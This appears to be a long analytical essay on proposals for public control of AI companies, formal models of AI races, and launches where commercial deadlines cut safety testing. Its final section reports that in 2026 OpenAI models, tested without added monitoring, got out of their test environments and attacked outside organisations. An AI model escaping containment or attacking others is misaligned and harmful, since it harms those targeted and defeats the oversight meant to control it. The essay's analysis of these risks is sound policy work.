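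The blogger argues that some form of nationalisation has to come first, because a government cannot credibly promise China a slowdown unless it controls the laboratories. The milder form the blogger proposes is close to what the government already does with weapons contractors. Officials would work inside the companies and could stop anything dangerous, and existing shareholders could keep their shares. That is hard to distinguish from a strict licensing regime with resident inspectors. If this arrangement would make a promise to China credible, then the power to stop development matters more than ownership.

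Public owners may also come to depend on the profits. The blogger objects to Sanders's plan to put half the shares of the big AI companies into a public fund because a country that paid for social programmes out of AI profits would find it harder to pause AI. After its gain on 30 November, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, so half of it would have been worth about $700 billion. A pause that lowered the share price by a tenth would have cost the public about $70 billion, and the senators who voted for it would have had to explain the loss. A tax on AI profits would create a weaker form of the same dependence, so people who want to regulate the companies and tax them more heavily face the problem too.

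A public laboratory could avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing and relying on general taxation. It would have to compete with hospitals and schools for that money. Anthropic's computing alone cost about $18 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, and its contracts imply far more later. A legislature might well refuse to pay that much, which would slow development. People who want public control for the sake of safety would probably count that as a success.

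## Disagreements on the left about what should replace private control

Critics of private AI companies disagree about what form public control should take. In the summer of 2026, American socialists and progressives argued over several proposals, most of them responses to a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders. One way to compare the proposals is by who could delay a launch and what that person would lose by doing so. A public official may be no more patient than a chief executive if voters or a minister would punish the official for a delay.

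### Half the shares

Sanders announced his plan in the New York Times on 1 June and introduced it in the Senate on 18 June as the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from large AI models, AI chips, data centres or advanced robotics would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, a hostile account from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. The government would receive half of every class of share, including those with extra votes, so the founders' share of the votes at Anthropic would fall from 50.1% to about 25%.

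A commission of seven would manage the shares in a public fund and appoint as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. They could not own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving, so they would lose no money of their own by slowing a company down, unlike most people who decide on launches now. The directors they appointed could put public safety ahead of profit without fear of a shareholder lawsuit.

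It is less clear that the fund's directors could slow down a launch. Executives usually decide on launches without a board vote. If the fund's directors held half the board seats, they could block a launch only if company rules required the board to approve it. Otherwise they would have to propose a delay, and a tied vote would defeat the proposal. The fund might win more than half the seats in practice, because many small shareholders don't vote.

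The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies' conduct, even as a side effect. This would prevent a cartel, but it would probably also stop the fund from making OpenAI and Anthropic pause together, although it would own half of each. Their chief executives say they cannot arrange a joint pause on their own. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule when the fund's directors at every company would be pursuing the same goals.

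A delay could cost the public money. The fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year, and Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that payments would start at more than $1,000 per person, or about $350 billion in all. If a long pause reduced the whole industry's value by a tenth, payments would fall by about $100 per person.

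The payments must not force the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive dividends too, so companies would have to pay out about $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together have sales of roughly $118 billion a year, although chipmakers and data-centre owners would also contribute. A commission that needed dividends this large would have a strong reason to want profitable products on the market soon.

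### What Altman and Trump offered

Altman asked to meet Sanders two days after the announcement. He supported public ownership in principle but not the 50% figure, Fortune reported, and he had been pitching a government stake to Trump's officials well before Sanders went public. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Trump said of a public stake that "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public". AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that Sanders suspected Altman and Trump hoped to "buy off the public" with 5%.

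A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. It would give the government a reason to want the share price to rise but almost no power to delay a launch. White House officials were divided over whether to put any shares into savings accounts for children or into a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Either way, the public would get money but no additional say over launches. Anthropic made its own offer in October, pledging 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company.

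Sanders was his bill's only sponsor, and the last action listed in BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) is its referral to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The Trump administration, meanwhile, has bought stakes in companies without asking Congress. It held shares in 41 companies by December, and Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

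### A government that profits from AI

Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier were among the first on the left to object, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They share the senator's aims but, like the One Thousand Means blogger, worry about giving the government a stake in the companies' profits. They expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do, and the government to relax rules and suppress the companies' competitors.

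Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They point to American public pension funds, whose duty to make money overrides other aims. But they wrote ten days before the bill appeared, and the bill would release the fund's directors from that duty. They also blame Norway's oil holdings for holding back its climate policy. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, however, owns at most 10% of any company, so its record is a poor guide to what a fund with a 50% stake would do.

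In 2022 the Norwegian government outlawed a strike by oil and gas workers on its first day to keep gas flowing to Europe during the war in Ukraine, according to the World Socialist Web Site. An American government that feared falling behind China might similarly refuse a safety pause, even if it didn't need the money.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather tax the companies, for instance on the energy their data centres use. They also want a "public option", AI models that public institutions build and run and that private companies would have to match to win customers. An energy tax would make rapid growth more expensive for every American developer at once, so none would lose its place to another. But neither measure would let anyone outside a company delay its launches, and the managers of the public model could delay only that model's releases.

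*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defended government stakes, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits. The government could also gain power over the companies without relying on their share prices. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the AI plan of Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, would make every frontier developer a public benefit corporation and put 50% plus one of its board seats under democratic control. That majority could pass a motion to delay a launch, which half the board could not do. A golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions, would require even less ownership. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel in 2025.

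The WSWS, a Trotskyist publication, rejects Sanders's plan outright. It argues that companies half-owned by the state would still be "driven by the pursuit of profit", with the government as a junior partner. It predicts that the plan would fuse the state with the AI monopolies and bring the Pentagon into their boardrooms, since the government already uses AI in war. It also expects that the government would bail the companies out to protect the value of its shares. The bill, which came out later, forbids using the fund's money to rescue failing AI companies, but Congress could still use other money and would have a reason to, because the public would share the losses.

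The World Socialist Web Site (WSWS) wants to expropriate the big technology companies and run them as public utilities controlled by their workers. No one would lose a job to AI, and workers would receive the productivity gains as a shorter week on full pay. Workers could then delay a new system, but they would wait longer for any shorter hours it might bring. They would have good reason to resist a system that threatened their jobs. But most would know little about whether a model might escape its restrictions, and the WSWS programme does not cover that danger.

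### Who would make the decisions

The socialist magazine Jacobin published differing replies to Sanders that summer. Ben Burgis and Dustin Guastella, who made the economic case for public ownership, praised the plan. Cecilia Rikap answered that owning a company is not the same as controlling it. She added that an American scheme would wrong the rest of the world, whose data also trained the models, and called for "international, democratic control". Of the bodies proposed in the debate, only an international one could slow American and Chinese developers together, but the governments leading the race would have to give up an advantage to create it.

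Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* agrees with Rikap that the left has paid too much attention to who holds the shares. It argues that public ownership can't be enough, since Trump wants public stakes too. It says the people AI affects should make the decisions, rather than elected officials, engineers or shareholders. They would start with how deeply AI affects each group, and the workers whose jobs it threatens may be the largest group with a stake.

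These workers would lose little by delaying a launch, and many would gain. Delaying a model that translates well benefits translators, whether or not the model is safe. The workers would slow automation, but they might not object to rushing out a model that helps criminals break into computers and automates nobody's job. The risk of a catastrophe is also spread over everyone, so a body in which people had a say according to how deeply AI affects them now would give more weight to lost jobs than to a future pandemic.

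A developer's employees know far more about its safety testing than outsiders do, but many of them own shares. Giving them a vote on launches could make it harder to delay one unless the company stopped paying them in equity.

In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*, another contributor doubts that a large government stake would achieve what socialists want while the very rich have so much influence over American politics, and proposes purpose trusts, which hold property to serve a stated purpose instead of enriching particular people. If a purpose trust owned an AI company, there would be no shareholders demanding a return, and the trustees would have to run the company for that purpose. Anthropic already has a trust that elects most of its directors, but investors still own the company.

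Trustees could order a delay without fear of a falling share price, though they would still have to pay for computers. Their willingness to wait would depend on the trust's purpose. Trustees charged with preventing accidents should be patient, while those charged with curing diseases might believe that each month of delay meant more deaths. The author sees it as an advantage that different trusts could pursue different visions of AI. That would protect against one bad owner, but the trusts could still race each other, as OpenAI raced DeepMind when OpenAI was a charity.

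### A movement against AI

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* rejects the other proposals' shared premise that AI would be worth having under better owners. It calls AI "a weapon of class war from above", arguing that investors spend billions putting knowledge into computers so that employers can pay workers less for theirs, and that a public fund would simply share in the savings. It advocates a socialist movement against AI.

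Such a movement could not order a delay, but it could make AI harder to build and sell. AP reports that residents across the United States have opposed data centres, and that Ohio and Virginia, which once courted them, have moved to reconsider their tax breaks. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. Residents who block a data centre may give up some local jobs and tax revenue, while workers who strike against AI risk their wages.

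Lower demand for AI could slow the race or speed it up. Potential profits would shrink, so investors would have less reason to fund a race. But a company that had already signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing would need its remaining customers more urgently, and might release new models sooner to keep them.

### Nationalising after a crash

On 23 August, after technology shares had been falling, Schneier and Nathan Sanders went further than they had in June. They proposed that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies failed in the markets, according to Schneier on Security. National laboratories would do the research under the supervision of Congress, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres. Researchers would earn civil-service pay. Public managers would limit training according to its costs and benefits, replacing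 the rival training runs that companies now use to impress investors.

This can be reconciled with their June argument, because they had worried that the government would protect the value of its shares, and after a collapse the shares would have little value to protect. The cost also looks manageable, since Congress already oversees about $200 billion a year of research spending, and Anthropic's computing in early 2026 cost about 9% of that.

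The director of a national laboratory could delay a release without losing any shares, but Congress might cut the laboratory's budget if a rival pulled ahead, and the plan leaves Google, Meta and xAI in private hands. The plan would also take effect only after investors had stopped funding the two companies' race, when commercial pressure to hurry might already be weaker across the industry. That looks remote for now, because Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of November.

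### Who could delay a launch

| Proposal | Who could order a delay | What they would lose | Does the profit motive remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | The fund's directors, if they had a majority or launches needed board approval | None of their own money; public payments would fall with share prices | Yes, private investors keep half |
| A 5% government stake | Company executives, as now | Sales and the value of their shares | Yes |
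| Taxes and a public option | Company executives; public managers for the public model only | Executives: sales and share value; public managers: users | Yes |
| El-Sayed's plan | A board majority under democratic control | Depends on who appoints them | Yes, with a duty to the public |
| Control by the people affected | Mainly workers whose jobs are at risk | Little; many would gain | Only if private investors keep shares |
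| Purpose trusts | Trustees | Progress towards the trust's purpose, and income | No, but the need for revenue does |
| Movement against AI | Nobody directly; strikers and residents could obstruct | Wages, local jobs or tax revenue | Yes, unless the movement wins |
| WSWS | Workers in control of the companies | Time off that AI might have allowed | No |
| National laboratories | Laboratory directors or Congress | Perhaps their budget; no shares | Only at the companies left private |

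Most of these proposals leave someone with a financial reason to hurry. A listed company half owned by the public must still win customers, pay for its computers and satisfy its other shareholders. A purpose trust has no shareholders to satisfy, but it still needs customers unless donors or taxpayers pay for the computing.

Sanders's bill would increase revenue pressure on some developers. It gives companies 90 days to separate their AI operations from their other businesses, so that the public gets half of the AI business alone. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory would then lose the advertising income that now lets them wait for AI revenue. The bill counts data centres as AI businesses, so DeepMind might keep some of Google's cloud income, but Meta has no comparable business to fund its models.

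## Whether a race needs a profit motive: what formal models show

A purpose trust with no shareholders could still rush to beat a rival, and so could a national laboratory. Whether a race needs a profit motive is partly a question of logic, and economists and philosophers have built formal models to answer it. These models reduce the race to a few quantities, such as the value of winning and how much haste improves the odds of winning. They are used to work out what the competitors would do if each responded as well as it could to the others. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

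### Enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early paper modelling an AI race, barely mentions money. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.9, there is a 10% chance of disaster, however careful the other teams were.

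A team that builds a safe AI receives a payoff of 1, and everyone receives 0 in a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse a rival's win is than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two labs both keep full safety and have an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other does not, its chance of winning rises to 0.8 (the figures are made up). Each lab values its own success at 1 and its rival's at 1 − e. Keeping full safety is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − e) = 1 − 0.5e, and cutting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (1 − e) = 0.92 − 0.2e. Cutting is therefore the better choice once e exceeds about 0.27. A lab that thinks a rival's success would be three-quarters as good as its own keeps full safety, but one that thinks it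 would be only half as good cuts it.

The other lab then has to decide whether to follow. The table gives the lab's expected payoff in all four cases.

| | Rival keeps full safety | Rival cuts to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps full safety | 1 − 0.5e | 0.92 − 0.72e |
| Lab cuts to 0.9 | 0.92 − 0.2e | 0.9 − 0.45e |

If the rival has cut, the lab does better by cutting too when e is above about 0.07. So when e is between 0.07 and 0.27, neither lab would cut first, but each would cut if the other did. If both cut, each again has an even chance of winning, but they have added a 10% risk of disaster.

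This arithmetic is the same wherever e comes from. In a winner-take-all market, an owner who cares only about returns has an e of 1, the highest value in the model, because their shares become worthless whether a rival succeeds or a disaster happens. Someone who expects to die in the disaster has a much lower e with the same money at stake, because dying is far worse than losing a fortune. Distrust can also raise e, as it did for Musk when he feared what DeepMind would do with AGI, and so can the wish for credit.

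Suppose e is 0.4 for both labs, with 0.25 due to money and 0.15 to pride and distrust. Removing the money would lower e to 0.15, and neither lab would cut precautions first. But if both had already cut them, neither would restore them alone. A change of ownership could therefore prevent this race, but could not end it unless the labs also agreed to restore their precautions together.

### Rivals and information

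Armstrong and colleagues also worked out how much safety each of n teams would choose if no team knew any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly wins a little more often, and each extra win is worth its safety level times e. But it also takes more risk in the one in n races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals µ/(en), where µ is the maximum capability. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If µ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety.

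If µ is 2 and the enmity e is 1, two teams choose full safety, but four teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Halving e would lead the four teams to choose full safety. In this version of the model, halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

More information usually makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same µ and e, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone can see the ranking, the leader also cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. Frontier developers are probably closest to this last case, since they publish their models' test scores and Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few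 months apart.

Adding teams increases the danger except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that gambled. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

### When more firms mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI might be catastrophic, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago policy school where two of the three economists work. In the model, if the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among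 more firms, each firm devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed rather than safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

In their model, every firm also races once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, for example, that whoever builds AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 1,000, and that success is worth 100 to the winner alone. A firm with no rivals would not build it, because it would expect to lose 120. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm expects to lose 200 by staying out and only 160 by joining and winning half the time. As Dziuda puts it, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

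The founders who believed that AI was coming whatever they did reasoned this way, and their argument also fails if the newcomer adds too much to the danger. In the example, the firm would do better to stay out if its entry raised the risk of catastrophe above about 24%.

The competitors in this model are firms, but a ministry that valued being first as highly, and had to divide its budget in the same way, would make the same choices. RAND's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a competition between countries. In that model, a catastrophe that would strike every country has no effect on when they deploy, however large it is, because each country would suffer it whether it moved first or let a rival do so.

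In the Chicago model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because firms spend part of the extra on safety. An energy tax like the one Nathan Sanders and Schneier favour would therefore slow an industry of a few firms but might also make its AGI more dangerous. That is a reason to combine such a tax with a rule on safety spending.

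*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), a paper from a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches a different result about the number of competitors. In its model, the danger to everyone depends on the least restrained competitor. Being more careful than the most reckless rival lowers a lab's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the labs end up equally reckless. When survival matters much more to them than winning, the danger is greatest with two competitors, because with many rivals a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins.

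The two results rest on different assumptions. In the 2026 model, safety uses resources that a firm could have put into speed, and the industry's total resources are fixed. In the 2025 model, the only downside of restraint is a weaker product. Neither model describes the industry exactly. Safety testing does use staff and computing that could go to research, but a new developer brings its own investors' money rather than simply taking a share of a fixed pool.

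Polborn's model also gives a reason to doubt that smaller profits would be enough to prevent recklessness. If a slight technical edge almost always decides the winner, competitive pressure leads every competitor to abandon restraint, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit release new AI models that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm either releases its model or holds it back for testing. A safe model earns a profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe in the period when the firm releases it, and the firm pays part of the damage. Everyone then knows the model is unsafe, and the firm withdraws it. Testing catches some unsafe models and never flags a safe one as unsafe.

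The results depend mostly on two further assumptions. One is that a firm that releases a safe model in the first period keeps more than half the market if its rival follows in the second. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this first-mover advantage, including that users' data improves the model and that customers face switching costs. The other assumption is that the two firms' risks are correlated, because developers build their models in similar ways and may repeat the same mistakes.

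To see how rivalry causes haste, suppose two firms each have a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, and testing catches every fault. A catastrophe costs the firm responsible ten times what a monopolist would earn in one period. If the firms acted together, they would wait for testing, because releasing untested models loses money on average in the first period and reveals no faults that testing would miss.

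If the first mover keeps 70% of the market, however, each firm does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does. Both release, and each earns 0.42 of a monopolist's profit for one period, less than the 0.47 it would have earned if both had waited. If the first mover keeps only 60%, neither firm would release alone, but each would release if the other did, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. The two labs with e between 0.07 and 0.27 were in the same position. If the first mover keeps 55%, both firms wait.

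When testing is this reliable, correlation between firms' models makes a race more likely. Two firms with similar models are more likely to both have safe models and share the market, which is when a head start is valuable.

Rivalry can also make firms wait too long. If the two firms' models have exactly the same flaws, one firm's release shows the other whether its own model is safe, without the other taking any risk. Suppose that testing catches only three-quarters of unsafe models, that there is a 14% chance both models are unsafe, and that the first mover keeps 60% of the market. The firms would earn 0.16 each if both released now and 0.12 each if both waited. But a firm that released alone would lose a little money, while its rival would earn 0.34. Each therefore waits to learn from the other's release, which economists call free-riding, and neither releases.

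The firms' delay is too long only when judged by their own profits. Choi and colleagues find that no firm should release in the first period if a catastrophe would do enough harm to society and the two periods matter about equally. A delay that reduces the firms' profits may therefore be better for everyone else.

In the general results, as the chance of an unsafe model rises, the market tends to move from racing to excessive waiting, and then to a point where no firm would release early even without a rival. A race is therefore most likely when the danger looks modest.

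Making firms pay for the harm they cause does not end the race by itself. Choi and colleagues calculate the share of the damage a firm must bear to align its interests with society's. If consumers gain as much from a safe model as the firm earns, that share is half. Two firms acting together would then make the right choice, but competing firms could still release too early because each wants the larger share of the market. The calculation also ignores the possibility that a firm cannot pay for the largest disasters. Firms in the model cannot spend more on safety, so it covers only the timing of a release and not the quality of the work before it.

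### Payoffs that nobody has measured

All these models make assumptions about what the competitors want. They can show that distrust alone would be enough for a race, but not whether e at a real developer is 0.1 or 0.9, or how much of it comes from money. Field studies, such as those of scientists racing for credit, are better evidence about motives.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, breaks the urge to race into parts more fully than the others do. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing to devote to making AI more capable. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it.

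Under a common rule for all three labs, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by 0.25 percentage points, which reflects only the loss from waiting for the reward. A racing lab will delay only for a reduction of 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 7.5 come from the contest for a commercial prize. Racing labs finish in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take 69.

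Gan assumed much of the result in these figures, in which the prize seems to account for nearly everything. The model takes as given that racing labs spend half their computing on research, and Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever value produces that share. The 7.5 is therefore what the other causes leave unexplained.

The effect of removing the contest also depends on the order in which Gan removes the causes. Removing it first closes about 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after each lab already has to count all the danger it creates closes only 39%. Gan calls the prize commercial, but the equations would be the same if the labs were competing for glory.

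Another assumption of these models is that racing serves the competitors' interests, at least given what the others do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, some developers may be racing because they have misjudged their own interests, and new owners with the same beliefs would make the same mistake.

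### What a change of owner would alter

Capping owners' returns would reduce the part of e that comes from money. Gan's model gives a rough idea of the effect if the cap covered every lab and the prize were entirely money. The prize is initially worth three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the cap cut the prize by two-thirds, the formula implies that the race would take about 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. Those probabilities come from one forecasting group's scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

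A cap on a single lab, such as OpenAI's in 2019, would do less because it would not bind rivals such as Google. In Polborn's model, the competitor that most wants to win determines how reckless all of them are, so turning six of the seven main developers into charities would change nothing if the seventh most wanted to win. In the Chicago model, by contrast, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too. Gan's results lie between these two, with rivals hardly responding to a little restraint by one lab but slowing down somewhat in response to a lot.

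Owning shares in a rival also lowers e, as Google's stake in Anthropic does for Alphabet's shareholders. An investor with equal stakes in every developer would have no financial reason to care which came first.

In the model of release timing, a single owner of both firms, public or private, would choose the release date that maximised their combined profit. Sanders's fund could not do this, because his bill bars it from coordinating the companies.

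Nationalisation might do much less for safety if it left one American and one Chinese laboratory racing each other. In the version of the *Racing to the Precipice* model where nobody knows any team's capability, safety depends on the number of competitors multiplied by their enmity, so four companies with an enmity of 0.5 would choose the same safety level as two states with an enmity of 1. Polborn's model suggests that two could even be the worst number of competitors.

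A new owner would not by itself change the first-mover advantage, which depends on how easily customers can switch and how much a lab learns from its users. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open models, which would give customers cheap alternatives to the leader. Gan finds that if every lab published its research findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A public owner could order publication, but a law could also require it of private companies. Gan's model does not account for foreign rivals also reading the findings.

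State ownership could make early releases more attractive if the government claimed immunity from lawsuits, because the laboratory would then pay for less of the damage it caused.

A non-profit laboratory has no owners to enrich, so part of its e should disappear. The part that comes from needing customers' money would remain unless someone else paid for its computers whether or not it won the race.

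## Whether commercial deadlines have shortened safety testing: the launch record

A company with a launch date has to choose between testing an AI system for longer and releasing it sooner. These choices are better evidence about motives than any formal model, but outsiders rarely see how a company made them.

Most of what the public knows comes from news investigations. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* (April 2023) drew on 15 current and former employees of the two companies, and Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on 18 at Google. Reporters for both also saw internal documents. A Washington Post report on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reprinted in the Sun Journal, relied on three unnamed people. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) combined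 employees' accounts with emails its reporters had seen. Google's safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late, and anyone could see that it was missing, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

| Launch | Missing or shortened safety work | Rival event or deadline nearby | Who says so | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat (Microsoft), February 2023 | Microsoft went ahead despite written warnings from ethics staff | ChatGPT's success from November 2022 | Employees and documents, in The New York Times | Six years of work on AI ethics let it move quickly but thoughtfully |
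| Bard (Google), March 2023 | Managers went ahead after two reviewers recommended blocking the release | Google's "code red" over ChatGPT; Bing chat six weeks earlier | Employees and documents, in The New York Times and Bloomberg | It was a limited experiment with extra guardrails |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), May 2024 | One week for new tests of catastrophic risks | A launch date set by OpenAI's leaders; Google's developer conference a day later | Three unnamed people, in the Sun Journal; OpenAI confirms the week | The week was enough, and it cut no corners |
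| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), March 2025 | Safety report three weeks late | ChatGPT's new image mode, at about the same time | Public record; Nolan and Kahn | Testing was rigorous, and a fuller report would follow |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), April 2025 | No safety report | None reported | OpenAI itself | It was not a frontier model |
| o3 (OpenAI), April 2025 | Days of testing for some evaluators, against six months for GPT-4 | New models from Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek | Eight unnamed staff and testers, via The Decoder | Automated tests are quicker |
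| Unreleased OpenAI models, 2026 | No extra monitoring of models during tests | Planned release dates | Two unnamed employees and emails, in The New York Times | It takes all reports seriously but needs to move faster |

### Microsoft and Google after ChatGPT

The profit motive alone cannot explain why Google became less cautious after ChatGPT appeared, because Google wanted to make money before then too. In 2020 it announced a chatbot called Meena, then judged it too risky to release, according to The New York Times. A month after ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Employees told Bloomberg that the leaders expected the public to forgive faults in anything Google called an experiment. Jen Gennai, who ran the group that reviewed Google's AI products, told her staff that a score of 80 or 85% on "fairness" (freedom from bias) might be enough for a launch, though child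 safety still required 100%.

Staff who tried Bard before its release found that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would end in a crash. In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the review told The New York Times that she removed the recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. She replied that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders from product, research and business had made the decision. Both sides agree that executives released Bard after seeing a list of its risks.

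A rival's success prompted the change, but it alarmed Google largely because of money. Google was trying to revive a maturing search business, and Samsung was reportedly considering Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its devices. Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft's launch event, and its press office gave a journalist at Fast Company Middle East only a couple of hours' notice. Scientists then found a factual error in Google's advertisement for Bard, and the error wiped $100 billion off the company's market value, according to MIT Technology Review (2023). Despite this loss, Google opened Bard to the public about six weeks later, after nearly 7,000 employees had viewed an internal message calling it "worse than useless".

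Unlike Google, which was defending its own market, Microsoft was attacking a rival's. In about May 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, Microsoft's ethics staff wrote that they feared the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. No competitor had a popular chatbot yet, so his push looks more like the pursuit of an opportunity than fear of losing.

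In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that its lead is sometimes only a matter of weeks. Choi and colleagues' model of release timing depends on this first-mover advantage. But Schillace wrote the email after Bing chat had launched, so it is better evidence of how Microsoft's managers were thinking than of why they chose the launch date.

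### A week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The testers had one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of three unnamed sources told the Washington Post.

A representative of the testing team, who also declined to be named, said a week was sufficient but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed the tests in advance and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI was paying extra to save time, so it seems unlikely that it was trimming safety work to save money.

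The team had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that had already passed. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that a bad result would not delay the launch.

Testing of GPT-4o had begun before that week. Outside specialists who attack models to find their faults had worked on versions of it since early March, about two and a half months before the launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude compiled that list from developers' own documents, and a human only spot-checked it. Most employees also expected GPT-4o to pass.

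William Saunders, an OpenAI engineer who had resigned that February, before GPT-4o's release, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet release dates. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate o3.

### The emails about monitoring

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they thought nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during capability tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, The New York Times reports. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months after their warning, OpenAI's models got out of their test environments and attacked outside organisations.

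The executives wanted the test results quickly and gave up supervision to get them, so the problem would not have shown up in a count of testing days. Longer tests without better monitoring might have been worse, since the models would have had more time to escape.

It is unclear why the release had to be on time. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI was selling to a large customer base, competing with Anthropic and Google, and preparing to file for a share listing, and any of these could have set the date. The executives may also have thought the danger was small. The delay they wanted to avoid was probably short, since OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks when it extended its monitoring that August.

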